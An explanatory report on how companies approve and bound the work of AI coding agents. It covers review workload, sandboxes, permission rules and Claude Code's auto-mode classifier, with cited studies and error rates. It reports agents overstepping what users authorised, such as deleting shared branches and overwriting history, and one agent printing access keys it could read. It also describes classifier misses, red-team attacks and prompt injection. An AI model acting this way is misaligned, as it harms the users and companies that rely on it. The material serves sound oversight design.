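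This is hard to reconcile with how reviewers describe themselves. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61.1 per cent reported requiring more evidence for AI-written changes. If they couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 43.9 per cent would typically block an AI-written change, but only 19.4 per cent would block a human-written one. They may be more careful with whole pull requests than the experiment's participants were with small revisions. They may also be describing how they intend to review, which may not be how they always do it. A company shouldn't rely on engineers' suspicion of AI to make their approvals careful.

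None of these studies measured the share of serious faults that working engineers catch in AI-written pull requests. That share is *d* in the cost formula, so a company has to estimate it itself.

### Running an approval

The company starts by naming one approver for each activity, with a deputy for when she is away. She should be able to do the work herself, or at least say how it is most likely to go wrong. Seniority is only a rough substitute for that ability, although Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes (The Straits Times, *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). The approver also shouldn't be the person who briefed the agent, because a mistake in the instructions will look correct to whoever wrote them.

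She then needs *evidence that doesn't come only from the agent*. An agent can write the code, the tests and the summary, and the same misunderstanding may affect all three. Tests that existed before the task are better evidence, as is a total from another department. The approver can also work through a difficult case herself. For a change to partial refunds, she might take one discounted order, calculate the refund on paper, and compare it with what the new code pays. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55.2 per cent said that reasoning through critical cases themselves is what most often satisfies them about an AI-written change, compared with 28.5 per cent for human-written changes.

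Changes should be small and have one purpose each. Complexity makes reviewers accept more mistakes, and an approver who can understand the whole change at once is more likely to notice what is missing. A short explanation also helps. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, from the same survey, that practitioners will spend effort on AI-written changes if these have a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, checks beyond the automated tests, and someone responsible for the code after the merge. Without these, the reviewer has to do the missing work.

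*Rejecting a change should be as easy as approving it.* She should be able to send work back with one sentence, because she will be tempted to let a doubtful change through if she has to write a page of explanation or repair the fault herself. This ought to be easier with an agent than with a colleague, because an agent can redo an afternoon's work in minutes and nobody's feelings are at stake. If she doesn't answer, the change should wait. Her manager also shouldn't judge her by how many changes get merged.

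Finally, she *records the reason* for her decision in a sentence that could apply only to this change, because "Looks good" won't help anyone trying to understand the decision six months later. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI-written pull requests that had no comments or discussion. Projects merged some that substantially increased the complexity of the code, and the study's quality measures couldn't explain why some pull requests were accepted and others rejected. The people who decided may have had good reasons, but nobody can learn from them because they weren't recorded in the pull requests.

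### A schema migration, from plan to deletion

The payments company's database can store only one refund per payment. Shopkeepers want to refund an order in several parts, so each refund needs its own record. An agent has to design the new layout and move about 240,000 existing refunds into it while payments continue. The senior database engineer approves the agent's work, and a different engineer briefs the agent.

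The agent's first plan creates the new records, copies the refunds across and deletes the old field, all in one night. She rejects it within five minutes because the deletion could not be undone quickly. The second plan keeps the old field for 30 days. During that time, the software writes each new refund in both places, and it starts reading from the new records only after the two have been compared. Deleting the old field becomes a separate job. She approves this plan on condition that the agent checks with her if it needs to change the order of the steps.

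The agent divides the work into four small pull requests and rehearses the copying on a duplicate database with invented card numbers. Its tests all pass, including one that compares the number of refunds before and after. She still asks the accounts department how much the company has paid out in refunds, and finds that the new records total $18,400 less.

The agent traces the difference to 812 old refunds, which the company had recorded as negative payments until 2019. The copying script had left them out, and the test did not check for them because the agent had used the same definition of a refund in both, so she could not have discovered the omission from the test results.

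After a second rehearsal, the total matches the accounts to the cent, and she approves the code. Before approving the live run, she asks for proof that the team can return to the old layout. In rehearsal, the return takes six minutes. She schedules the run for 3 a.m. on a Tuesday, when few shops are trading, and stays available to stop it.

Thirty days later, the agent asks her to approve one command, which deletes the old field. She checks that the command names the right field, that no program has read the field for a month, and that the team can restore the database from a backup. The agent's account can't run the deletion without her approval.

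Her record for the live run reads: "Totals match accounts after adding 812 pre-2019 refunds. Return to old layout rehearsed, six minutes. No new access to card data." With the original request attached, the record also covers what the card standard requires for a change to live systems. She has spent less than two hours in all, with 15 minutes on the two plans, 50 on the code, 30 on the live run and 10 on the deletion.

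### When there are more changes than hours

The company can spare two hours for a migration that happens a few times a year, but routine changes add up. If agents raise the number of changes from 10 to 40 a day, and each takes 30 minutes to review, review time grows from 5 hours a day to 20. If an engineer can review carefully for two and a half hours a day, the company needs eight reviewers instead of two. If it still has two, either 30 changes a day join a queue or each review shrinks to seven and a half minutes. Shorter reviews are more likely, because a hurried approval is harder to notice than a queue.

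*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company that set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

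The number of changes these people reviewed with a written comment rose by roughly two-thirds, but output grew faster, so the share with a comment fell to 21 per cent. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that the missing reviews would have prevented few faults that appear quickly. It doesn't rule out slower harms, such as security holes or code that nobody understands.

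There are four common remedies, compared here using invented figures for the payments company's 40 changes a day:

| Remedy | Example | Hours saved per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer approval points | Stop asking about 20 routine commands per change, at 15 seconds each | 3.3 | Preventing harm during the work now depends on automated checks and boundaries |
| Risk tiers | Let 24 low-risk changes through without approval | 12 | A change in the wrong tier gets no review |
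| AI review first | Cut each human review from 30 minutes to 20 | 6.7 | AI may not know the company's own rules |
| Smaller changes | Split 40 changes into 80, at 12 minutes each | 4 | More interruptions, and a fault may lie between two pieces |

Reducing the number of approval points is the easiest remedy to adopt, because people seem to catch little in routine prompts. It saves time on approvals but does not reduce the 20 hours of code review.

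*Risk tiers* save the most, but setting them wrongly could also do the most damage. The 24 low-risk changes would become bounded autonomous, so they need boundaries. People should define the tiers using facts that the agent can't influence, such as which part of the system a change touches, and shouldn't let the agent rate its own work. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking which code people no longer read.

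*AI review* detects some kinds of fault very well and others unreliably. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests in which an AI reviewer found every planted textbook fault, such as a loop that stops one step too early. For faults that broke only the conventions of a particular business, such as an insurance calculation that always assumed a 365-day year, detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. Each test used only five short functions, but the pattern is plausible because a reviewer can't apply a rule it has never seen. The company can improve the results by writing down its refund rules and giving them to the AI reviewer.

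AI reviewers also produce comments that someone has to read. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), projects adopted 16.6 per cent of code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5 per cent of those from people. An estimated saving of ten minutes per review may therefore be too high.

Bloomberg's experience with smaller changes is encouraging. *Pomona* (2026) describes an agent there that proposes small improvements to existing code. The team accepted 32 of its 39 pull requests, 28 of them without further edits, and half of the 39 were closed within 2 hours and 14 minutes. These were simple tidying jobs, so more important work may not go as smoothly. Twenty-five of the accepted changes drew no comment beyond the mandatory review, which could mean they were plainly correct or nobody looked closely.

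The payments company combines the remedies. Risk tiers leave 16 changes a day for human approval. If having AI review them first cuts each approval to 20 minutes, they take 5 hours and 20 minutes a day, about as much time as the company spent before. If the queue still grows, the managers can stop agents from opening new pull requests while ten are waiting, since customers don't benefit from code that is waiting for approval.

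### Testing whether approval is a decision

Four tests can help show whether an approver studies each change or approves changes without reading them. The easiest tests use data the company already has.

*Rejection rates* give an upper limit on how many faults an approver catches. She can't stop more faulty changes than she rejects, so if a fraction *r* of changes is rejected and a fraction *p* has serious faults, then

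*d* ≤ *r* / *p*

If 2 per cent of changes have serious faults and a reviewer rejects or requests corrections to 1 per cent, she catches at most half of the faulty changes. A high rejection rate is little evidence that she catches them, because she may be objecting to style while missing faults. Yu and colleagues suggest taking a second look when one reviewer approves a long run of changes, showing reviewers the trend in their approval rate alongside data on later defects, and rotating reviewers. Rotation can put people in charge of code they don't know, so it is best limited to two or three engineers who are all competent to approve the activity.

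*Time per review* exposes the worst cases, such as a 400-line change approved in 40 seconds, too fast for anyone to have read it. The company should measure how long the approver has the change open, not how long it waits for her. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments became fewer, probably because changes sat in a queue. Review time is also easy to fake once people know the company is measuring it, since they can leave a change open during lunch.

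*Harmless planted faults* measure *d* directly. Someone adds a known fault to an ordinary-looking pull request, and a separate control prevents the merge even if the approver accepts it. The faults should resemble ones that would hurt the company, such as a refund that rounds the wrong way. Approvers should know that the company does this, but not when. This may make them more careful, which is welcome but could make the process look slightly better than it is.

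A few planted faults won't give a precise answer. If an approver catches ten out of 20, her true rate plausibly lies between 30 and 70 per cent, which is above the 25 per cent at which approval broke even in the earlier cost example. If she catches three, the range is about 5 to 36 per cent, and the company still can't say whether approval is worth its cost. It also helps to ask how sure she was, because an approver who is confident and wrong is especially dangerous: she won't ask for help. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment with 29 professional developers that measured their confidence as well as the faults they found and the time they took.

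In a *blind second review*, another engineer judges a sample of changes without seeing the first decision. Suppose the first reviewer finds eight faults and the second finds six, four of which the first also found. The first reviewer's *d* is then about 67 per cent (4 / 6). The same reasoning suggests that there were about 12 faults in all (8 × 6 / 4), two of which neither reviewer found. Both estimates are probably too optimistic, because the reviewers are likely to miss the same difficult faults. Reviewing two of the 40 daily changes twice would take an hour a day.

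The company tracks rejection rates and review times for all approvals. It uses planted faults and second reviews only for refund code and migrations, where a missed fault is expensive. If an approver does badly, the managers first check her workload and the evidence she receives.

### Who takes the blame

Measuring approvers this way raises the question of what happens to one who misses a real fault. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2016) analysed high-profile accidents in complex automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame for its failures, even if she had little control over what it did, and that this protects the system instead of the person.

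Software approval fits this description well. Suppose an engineer has seven and a half minutes to review each of 40 changes, with a summary written by the agent. She approves a change that overpays thousands of refunds, and investigators conclude that she should have been more careful. Nobody asks who set her workload, and the company carries on as before. The columnist in The Straits Times similarly argues that blaming whoever made the final decision may be unfair and may not lead to the right structural remedies. In Anthropic's experiment, 86 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command. If most people would make a mistake in the same conditions, it is hard to treat it as one person's negligence.

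Approval should carry a name because otherwise there may be nobody to answer for a change. The agent can't answer for its work, its supplier never saw the change, and team members can say they assumed someone else had checked it. A customer who has lost money is owed an explanation from a person. A named approver also has a reason to refuse a doubtful change. Practitioners seem to want clear ownership. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3 per cent named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written ones. Some open-source projects are making similar demands. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site, that found AI policies in 118 of them. About three-quarters of those policies required human involvement.

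The reply succeeds only if the approver has real authority, which requires enough time, independent evidence and the freedom to reject a change without suffering for it. Otherwise, the customer can learn from her signature whom to blame, but not what went wrong. She can answer for a decision without taking all the blame for it. She can fairly be expected to explain what she checked and why it persuaded her, and the manager who set her workload should have to explain that workload.

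The payments company therefore names two people for each human-approved activity: the approver and the manager responsible for the conditions the approver works under. When a serious fault gets through, the company gives the same change, with the same evidence and time limit, to five other engineers who haven't heard about the incident. If four of them approve it, the manager has to change the process before anyone discusses the approver's performance.

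## Setting boundaries for autonomous execution

The payments company has stopped approving each result for some tasks, such as small dependency updates, so nobody looks for mistakes in that work before they take effect. The company relies instead on *boundaries*, which limit what an agent may touch, spend or do. It needs several kinds, because a spending limit won't stop an agent from deleting a file.

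### Kinds of boundary

| Kind | Example | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Update libraries already in use and add no new ones | A program that rejects pull requests containing any other change |
| Files | Edit the list of libraries; only read the rest of the repository | A *sandbox*, in which the operating system refuses access to other files |
| Credentials | An account that can open pull requests but not merge them | The service that hosts the repository |
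| Network | Download libraries from one approved address | A filter that refuses other connections |
| Environment | Work on a disposable copy with no customer data | A *container*, an isolated space on a computer with no route to live systems |
| Money and time | Spend at most $5 and 20 minutes per update | The program that starts the agent, which can also end the run |
| Forbidden actions | Never delete a database | A rule that refuses the command, or an account without the right to delete |
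| Stopping | Hand over to a person after two failed attempts | A counter that the agent can't reset |

Credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems, usually deserve attention first. An agent with no password for the live database can't delete it, even if it misreads its task. Rules that block particular commands protect less. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that such a rule matches the usual wording of a command and isn't a security boundary around the program. A sandbox protects better than such a rule because it limits what the program can access, however the agent words the command.

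Teams can easily grant access by accident. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested four coding agents inside containers designed to isolate them, but the test software left four AI companies' access keys where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four keys, though no agent used another company's key. The payments company should therefore list everything an agent's account can open, not just what someone intended it to open.

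Limits on money and time are easy to set. Dhuri, for example, limited each step to 15 minutes. Such limits contain an agent that keeps retrying, but they do little to prevent a deletion that takes one second.

Limits can also be too narrow. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes AI models that chose a separate set of permissions for each task. In 11 per cent of tasks, one model withheld a permission that the agent needed, and another did so in 21 per cent. This matters less for a recurring activity, because people can write the permissions once and correct them after the first few failures.

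### Limits the system enforces and instructions the agent follows

Many teams write their limits in a file of instructions that the agent reads when it starts work. In Claude Code, this file only influences what the AI model tries to do, while the program itself enforces permission settings. An instruction such as "never put customer secrets in logs" is therefore weaker than a permission setting, even if it looks as firm.

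Instructions are weaker than permission settings partly because, unlike settings, they rely on the model to interpret them and keep them in context. The model must decide, for example, what counts as a secret and whether a particular file is a log. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a limit that a user states in conversation can also disappear when the software condenses a long session to save space.

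Someone who writes an instruction also gets no sign of whether anything enforces it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code. Only about 4 to 16 per cent of the security rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how strictly a match was defined. For example, a setting can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but no built-in control matches "Never commit secrets or tokens" because the built-in controls don't read the contents of a commit. Some teams may enforce their rules with their own software, which Yan didn't measure.

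Dhuri compared a one-page rules file with a *gate*, a filter that refused forbidden requests before they reached a simulated service. In 90 steps with the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked all five attempts. With no gate and a neutral file instead of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in seven of 45 runs.

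This shows that the gate worked, but it is weak evidence about the file. Five attempts are too few to compare, all five came from the same agent, and an error in the test software kept the gate on in most of the runs meant to test the file by itself. The file's one clear effect was harmful. Two of its rules conflicted on these tasks, because one required protection against duplicate requests and the other required doing exactly what the task specified. Three agents followed the task. The fourth added the protection, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99 to 68 per cent.

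Specific instructions can help a great deal. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and recorded whether they did more than the user had asked. Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated exactly what the user had authorised, but it overstepped in 17.1 per cent of otherwise identical cases without that statement. This result is compatible with Dhuri's, because a general rules file is very different from a precise statement about the current task.

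The software around the model also mattered. The same model overstepped its limits in 1.1 per cent of runs in a product that asks before continuing, and in up to 27.7 per cent of runs in more permissive products.

A sensible policy is to write the instruction and enforce whatever part a program can check. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends turning a written rule into an automated check if agents keep ignoring it. The agent must not be able to switch off that check. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026), which covers systems that build and release software, similarly allows only authorised developers to remove or bypass an approval gate.

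### Specifying what to delegate

Teams often scatter these decisions across prompts, tool settings and scripts. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) argue that these decisions belong in a system's requirements, where people agree on what the system must do before they build it. The paper proposes two documents.

The *Agency Justification Record* asks whether the task needs an agent at all. A task is a good candidate if it meets most of six criteria:

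- Nobody can fix the steps or their order in advance.
- The work depends on prose or other unstructured material.
- The work involves acting on other systems, and not just producing text.
- People or programs can tell whether the work is going well before harm occurs.
- The team can limit the harm.
- The team has set a measurable threshold at which an agent would be worth its extra complexity.

One of the two examples is an agent that coordinates patients' discharge from hospital and must cut delays by at least 20 per cent over 90 patient episodes. The other is an agent that comments on pull requests. It fails four of the six criteria, so a single call to an AI model is recommended instead. Some conditions rule out an agent regardless of the other criteria, including irreversible or high-stakes actions. Read strictly, this condition would also rule out the hospital agent, so it presumably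 applies only where no person approves the action.

If a task passes, the team writes an *Agentic Delegation Policy* with six parts:

- *Purpose*: the goal, what counts as success, and when to stop. Arora and colleagues note that "keep trying" is itself a decision about requirements, and that leaving it unstated is a common cause of runaway agents.
- *Authority*: which actions the agent may take alone, which it may only propose, and which it may never take.
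- *Information and memory*: which sources it may trust, and what it may remember for how long.
- *Coordination*: when it must ask a question, hand over the work or escalate.
- *Assurance*: the monitoring, logs and tests that would reveal a breach.
- *Evolution*: what the team must test again when the model, tools or instructions change.

The division of authority is the most useful idea because it applies to individual actions. Its first two levels match the bounded autonomous and human-approved models, and the third covers actions that are forbidden even with approval. Teams are most likely to forget evolution, since a supplier can replace the model without anyone at the company changing any code.

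The proposal is untested. It is based on advice from two senior practitioners and on worked examples, and Arora and colleagues present it as a starting point. It also lacks an entry for a named owner, which the payments company needs.

### A boundary for dependency updates

In its justification record, the payments company can justify an agent for only part of the work. Finding new versions, waiting a few days and running tests are fixed steps, and the former employee's script already did most of them. A script can't easily read a supplier's notes, work out which updates have to go together or find out why a test failed, so the company uses an agent for those tasks and a script for the fixed steps. It will keep the agent only if engineers spend half as many hours on updates after three months.

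The managers then write the boundary:

| Part | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New version numbers for libraries already in use, but no major versions; a seven-day wait unless the update closes a known security hole | A merge program, which rejects a pull request that alters anything else |
| Access | Read the repository, open pull requests, and download from the approved library address; no card data or live systems | Account permissions, a container and a network filter |
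| Required tests | All existing tests, a scan for known security holes, and a replay of 500 past payments and refunds in which every amount must match to the cent | The merge program; the agent can't edit the tests |
| Staged release | 5 per cent of shops for a day, then everyone; for security fixes, 25 per cent for five hours | The release system |
| Card systems | Security fixes go out under a signed blanket approval; other updates wait for the release manager | The release system |
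| Automatic rollback | Return to the previous version if 35 of the first 2,000 requests fail | The release system |
| Effort | 20 minutes, $5 and two attempts at a failing test | The program that starts the agent |
| Escalation | Major versions, new libraries, changes to the company's own code, and notes that mention rounding, currencies or encryption | The merge program, except for the notes, which rely on an instruction |
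| Owner | The head of the build tools team, with a named deputy | The company's record of activities |

The agent never merges or deploys anything. It opens a pull request, and the merge program accepts it only if the listed conditions hold. Even an agent misled by prompt injection in a supplier's notes could only open a bad pull request.

The replay can detect refunds that are slightly too small, which the staged release would miss. It also backs up the weakest rule in the table, because it may reveal a change in rounding that the agent overlooked in the notes.

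The release needs enough traffic to reveal a fault. Suppose the shopkeepers' website receives 40,000 requests a day and 1 per cent normally fail. A two-hour trial on 5 per cent of shops would cover about 167 requests and expect fewer than two failures, too few to show whether the failure rate had doubled. A full day would cover 2,000 requests and expect 20 failures. An alarm threshold of 35 failures would then trigger a false alarm in fewer than one release in 500 and catch a doubling about four times in five. Security fixes can't wait a day, so they go to more shops for a shorter time and still reach about 2,000 requests.

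Rollback restores the previous version of the software, but it can't undo everything the newer version did, such as sending a receipt to a customer or leaking data through a malicious library. Rolling back a security fix also reopens the vulnerability, so in that case the release system both rolls back and alerts the on-call engineer.

When the agent escalates, it names the library, the affected system, what it tried and the available choices. It merges nothing until someone answers. Delaying a security fix is dangerous, so a question about one goes to the head of security if nobody answers within four hours. Only the owner may change the boundary, and the agent's account can't edit the files that define it.

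### How auto mode approves actions

This boundary settles what can reach customers, but the agent still runs many commands while it works. The company could have a person approve each one, but people do that badly. Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI model as the approver instead. Each action goes through these steps:

1. The user's and company's own rules apply first. A *deny* rule blocks the action, an *ask* rule calls for a person, and an *allow* rule lets it through. Auto mode sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any command.
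2. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, mostly go ahead. Anthropic's reasoning is that people can review and reverse project edits later through the repository's history.
3. Nearly everything else goes to a *classifier*, a separate AI model. Its first stage is a fast yes-or-no filter with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage looks at the same action again and reasons about it before deciding.
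5. If the second stage also objects, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the work.

The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised the action; helping with the user's goal isn't enough. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a repository), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

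The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and hostile text in a file can't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier also has less information. If an agent cancels job 4812, for example, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked that number up or invented it.

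Auto mode's classifier also can't check what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that it reads. The paper's alternative runs each command in an isolated copy, shows an AI approver what changed, and discards the copy if the approver objects. On tasks in which a harmless-looking tool did hidden damage, harm occurred in 63 per cent of runs under auto mode and 7 per cent when this method replaced the classifier. These tasks were designed to expose this weakness, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary work. The method can't undo anything that has left the isolated copy.

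Auto mode's default rules fit the payments company's boundary well. By November 2026, they let an agent install libraries the project already listed, but blocked it from deploying to live systems, disabling automated checks, or merging a pull request that no person had approved. The company's agent doesn't need to take any of the blocked actions, because the merge program and release system handle merging and deployment.

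OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox with no network access by default and needs approval only to go beyond it. A second agent can judge those requests in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox stays just as strict. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with the second agent, which approves around 99 per cent of the requests it reviews. That approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is careful, whether the reviewer is an agent or a person.

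### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published the classifier's first error rates in March 2026. A *false positive* is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a *false negative* is a dangerous one that it allows.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, in 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negatives, in 52 real actions that overreached | 6.6% | 17% |

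The second stage makes auto mode usable by reducing interruptions. In a task with 500 harmless actions, the first stage alone would interrupt about 42 times, while the two stages together would interrupt about twice. But the second stage also allows some dangerous actions that the first caught. Because the sample was only 52 actions, the true miss rate on dangerous actions could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

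In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

Vague requests make this much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests with a deliberately unclear target or scope. Auto mode allowed 81 per cent of the unsafe actions that followed, partly because over a third of actions that changed something were project edits, which skip the classifier. But the classifier also allowed 70 per cent of the unsafe actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues say their 81 per cent isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because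 they purposely placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested an early version of auto mode.

The classifier did better in later tests. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack it with invented cases, then strengthened the classifier, which reduced its miss rate on those cases from 12 to 7 per cent. In the August experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands. A company cannot rely on a single error rate, because the rate depends heavily on how clearly people write their requests.

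The classifier therefore works best inside a firmer boundary. Suppose the payments company gives its agents 200 tasks a week and one task in 100 includes an attempt to overreach. A classifier that misses 17 per cent of these attempts would let one through about every three weeks. That will probably mean a damaged working copy if the agent has no credentials for live systems, but it could mean a damaged database if it does. Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments when it launched the feature.

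Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval in real use is hard to interpret. Serious harm that no one had explicitly requested appeared in 2.4 per cent of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of flagged manual sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 417 auto mode sessions and 159 manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 2.4 and 6.3 per cent even though the modes were equally safe. Differences in flagging could also hide a larger advantage for auto mode. Anthropic included only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, which may leave out the companies with the most sensitive code. The comparison modestly supports auto mode,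 and is more persuasive alongside the experiment with testers than alone.

### When the agent has to stop

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval. Users can't change these thresholds. The fallback catches both an agent that keeps attempting something it shouldn't do and one whose acceptable actions are being blocked by mistake. Users have more reason to read a prompt that follows three blocks than the fiftieth routine prompt of the day.

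The fallback requires a person to be present. In March, Anthropic wrote that an unattended run would end when it reached either limit. By November, its documentation described the agent as continuing to work after an action is blocked. A company that relied on the limit to end a failing overnight job would have lost that protection with a software update. OpenAI stops a run automatically after repeated denials. The payments company uses its own counter, which ends the run after three blocks and opens a ticket for an engineer.

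Counting blocked actions catches only problems that the classifier has noticed. The agent should also stop when it doesn't know enough to act safely. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists three things the agent needs to know at minimum: the intended action, the exact target, and whether the action affects a contained workspace or a shared live system. "Restart the unhealthy service" doesn't specify the exact target, and may not specify the environment. If an action is hard to reverse and any of the three is missing, the agent should ask.

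The company has to write that rule down, because auto mode encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions unless its instructions call for them. The company also has to check whether the rule works. *From Assistance to Agency* (2026) notes that the usual measures of build and release systems, such as build time and failure rate, don't cover escalation. The owner of dependency updates therefore reads every escalation for the first month and marks whether it was necessary. She also reads ten updates that went through without escalation, to look for any the agent should have escalated.

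### Whether this is still human approval

Auto mode replaces permission prompts with a classifier that checks what the user said for authorisation. One can reasonably argue that a person still approves the work, because the user gave that approval earlier.

The argument is convincing when the user named the action and its target. Auto mode requires roughly this before it lifts a block on a dangerous action. For example, "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the user has to name the branch whose history the agent will overwrite. The argument is much less convincing when the user said "clean up the PR" and the classifier inferred the rest. In most cases, people have approved the policy but nobody has considered the particular action. Actions that take effect this way are bounded autonomous, even if the product calls them something else.

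Approving a policy is still a real decision, and in some ways a better one than approving each action, because a manager can spend an afternoon on a set of rules while a user spends a few seconds on an approval prompt. The payment card industry's standards council similarly lets a person give blanket approval for security updates. But a mistake in a policy is repeated in every action it covers, including actions the approver didn't foresee.

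Anthropic also wrote most of this policy. Its default rules run to dozens of entries, and several 2026 versions of Claude Code added more. A company that accepts the defaults without reading them has approved very little of the policy. At the payments company, the head of security reads the full list, which Claude Code can print, and records the version. She then tests the rules on 50 past actions, including some that they should block, and repeats the test after each update. She adds a deny rule for anything that must never happen, because deny rules apply before the classifier evaluates the action.

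An activity can remain human-approved while auto mode handles the actions inside it. For example, an agent changing refund code can run tests and searches in auto mode without permission prompts, while an engineer still approves the plan and the pull request before the change reaches customers.

That reasoning fails when a single action can do the damage, because a later approval cannot prevent it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. The payments company follows that recommendation for live database migrations. An ask rule covers the command that starts a migration, so Claude Code waits for the senior database engineer's approval even if the classifier would have allowed the command.

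## How companies have divided authority in practice

The payments company is invented, so its arrangements are untested in practice. Several real companies have published accounts of how they divide work between engineers and agents. The five questions about authority apply to each company, as does the question of what made the division workable.

These accounts are good evidence that an arrangement is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it works. Companies wrote most of them about themselves, and several of those companies sell the agents they describe. A company that tried something similar and gave up has little reason to publish. Suppose 100 companies let agents merge their own changes, and it works well at 20 of them. If half of the successful companies and one in 20 of the others write about it, readers see ten successes and four failures, an apparent success rate of 71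 per cent instead of 20.

Microsoft is a partial exception, because its published count includes unsuccessful work. It tried a coding agent on the public repository for the core of .NET, its programming platform, and reported that the project had merged 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests. Some of the others may still have been open.

### OpenAI's agent-built product

In late August 2025, three OpenAI engineers started an internal product with an empty repository and a rule that nobody would write code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that five months later the product had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, all written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Hundreds of people at the company had used the product, some daily. The team, which has since grown to seven, estimates the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

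An engineer usually starts a task by describing it in a prompt. Codex writes the code and tests, reviews its own change, requests more reviews from other agents, and keeps revising until they have no objections. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents often merge their own. By February 2026, an agent given one prompt could reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it, record a second video showing the fix, and merge the change, escalating only if it needed a person's judgement. Some runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep.

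Lopopolo writes that humans "always remain in the loop", because they set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validate outcomes. But no named person has to approve each change, which makes much of this work bounded autonomous.

The team could hardly have reviewed all the code. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, reading a million lines once would take over 3,300 hours, and three engineers working full time have about 2,600 hours in five months. They spent their time on the environment the agents worked in instead.

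Their most important measure was probably a rigid architecture. The code in each part of the product is arranged in fixed layers, which may depend on one another in only one direction. Custom *linters*, programs that inspect code without running it, reject any change that breaks this rule, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the violation. Teams usually put off such strictness until they have hundreds of engineers, but Lopopolo considers it an early prerequisite for working with agents. The rules leave the method open where it doesn't matter. For example, Codex has to check the format of incoming data but can choose how.

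Early progress was slow because the agents lacked tools and information. When Codex failed at something, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex build it. Each change can now run in its own copy of the product with its own logs and measurements, so an agent can test a request such as "start in under 800 milliseconds" by itself. The team dropped its single large instruction file, which took up context needed for the task and quickly went out of date. A file of about 100 lines now points to documents elsewhere in the repository. If the engineers settle a design question in a chat, agents can't follow the decision until somebody records it in the repository.

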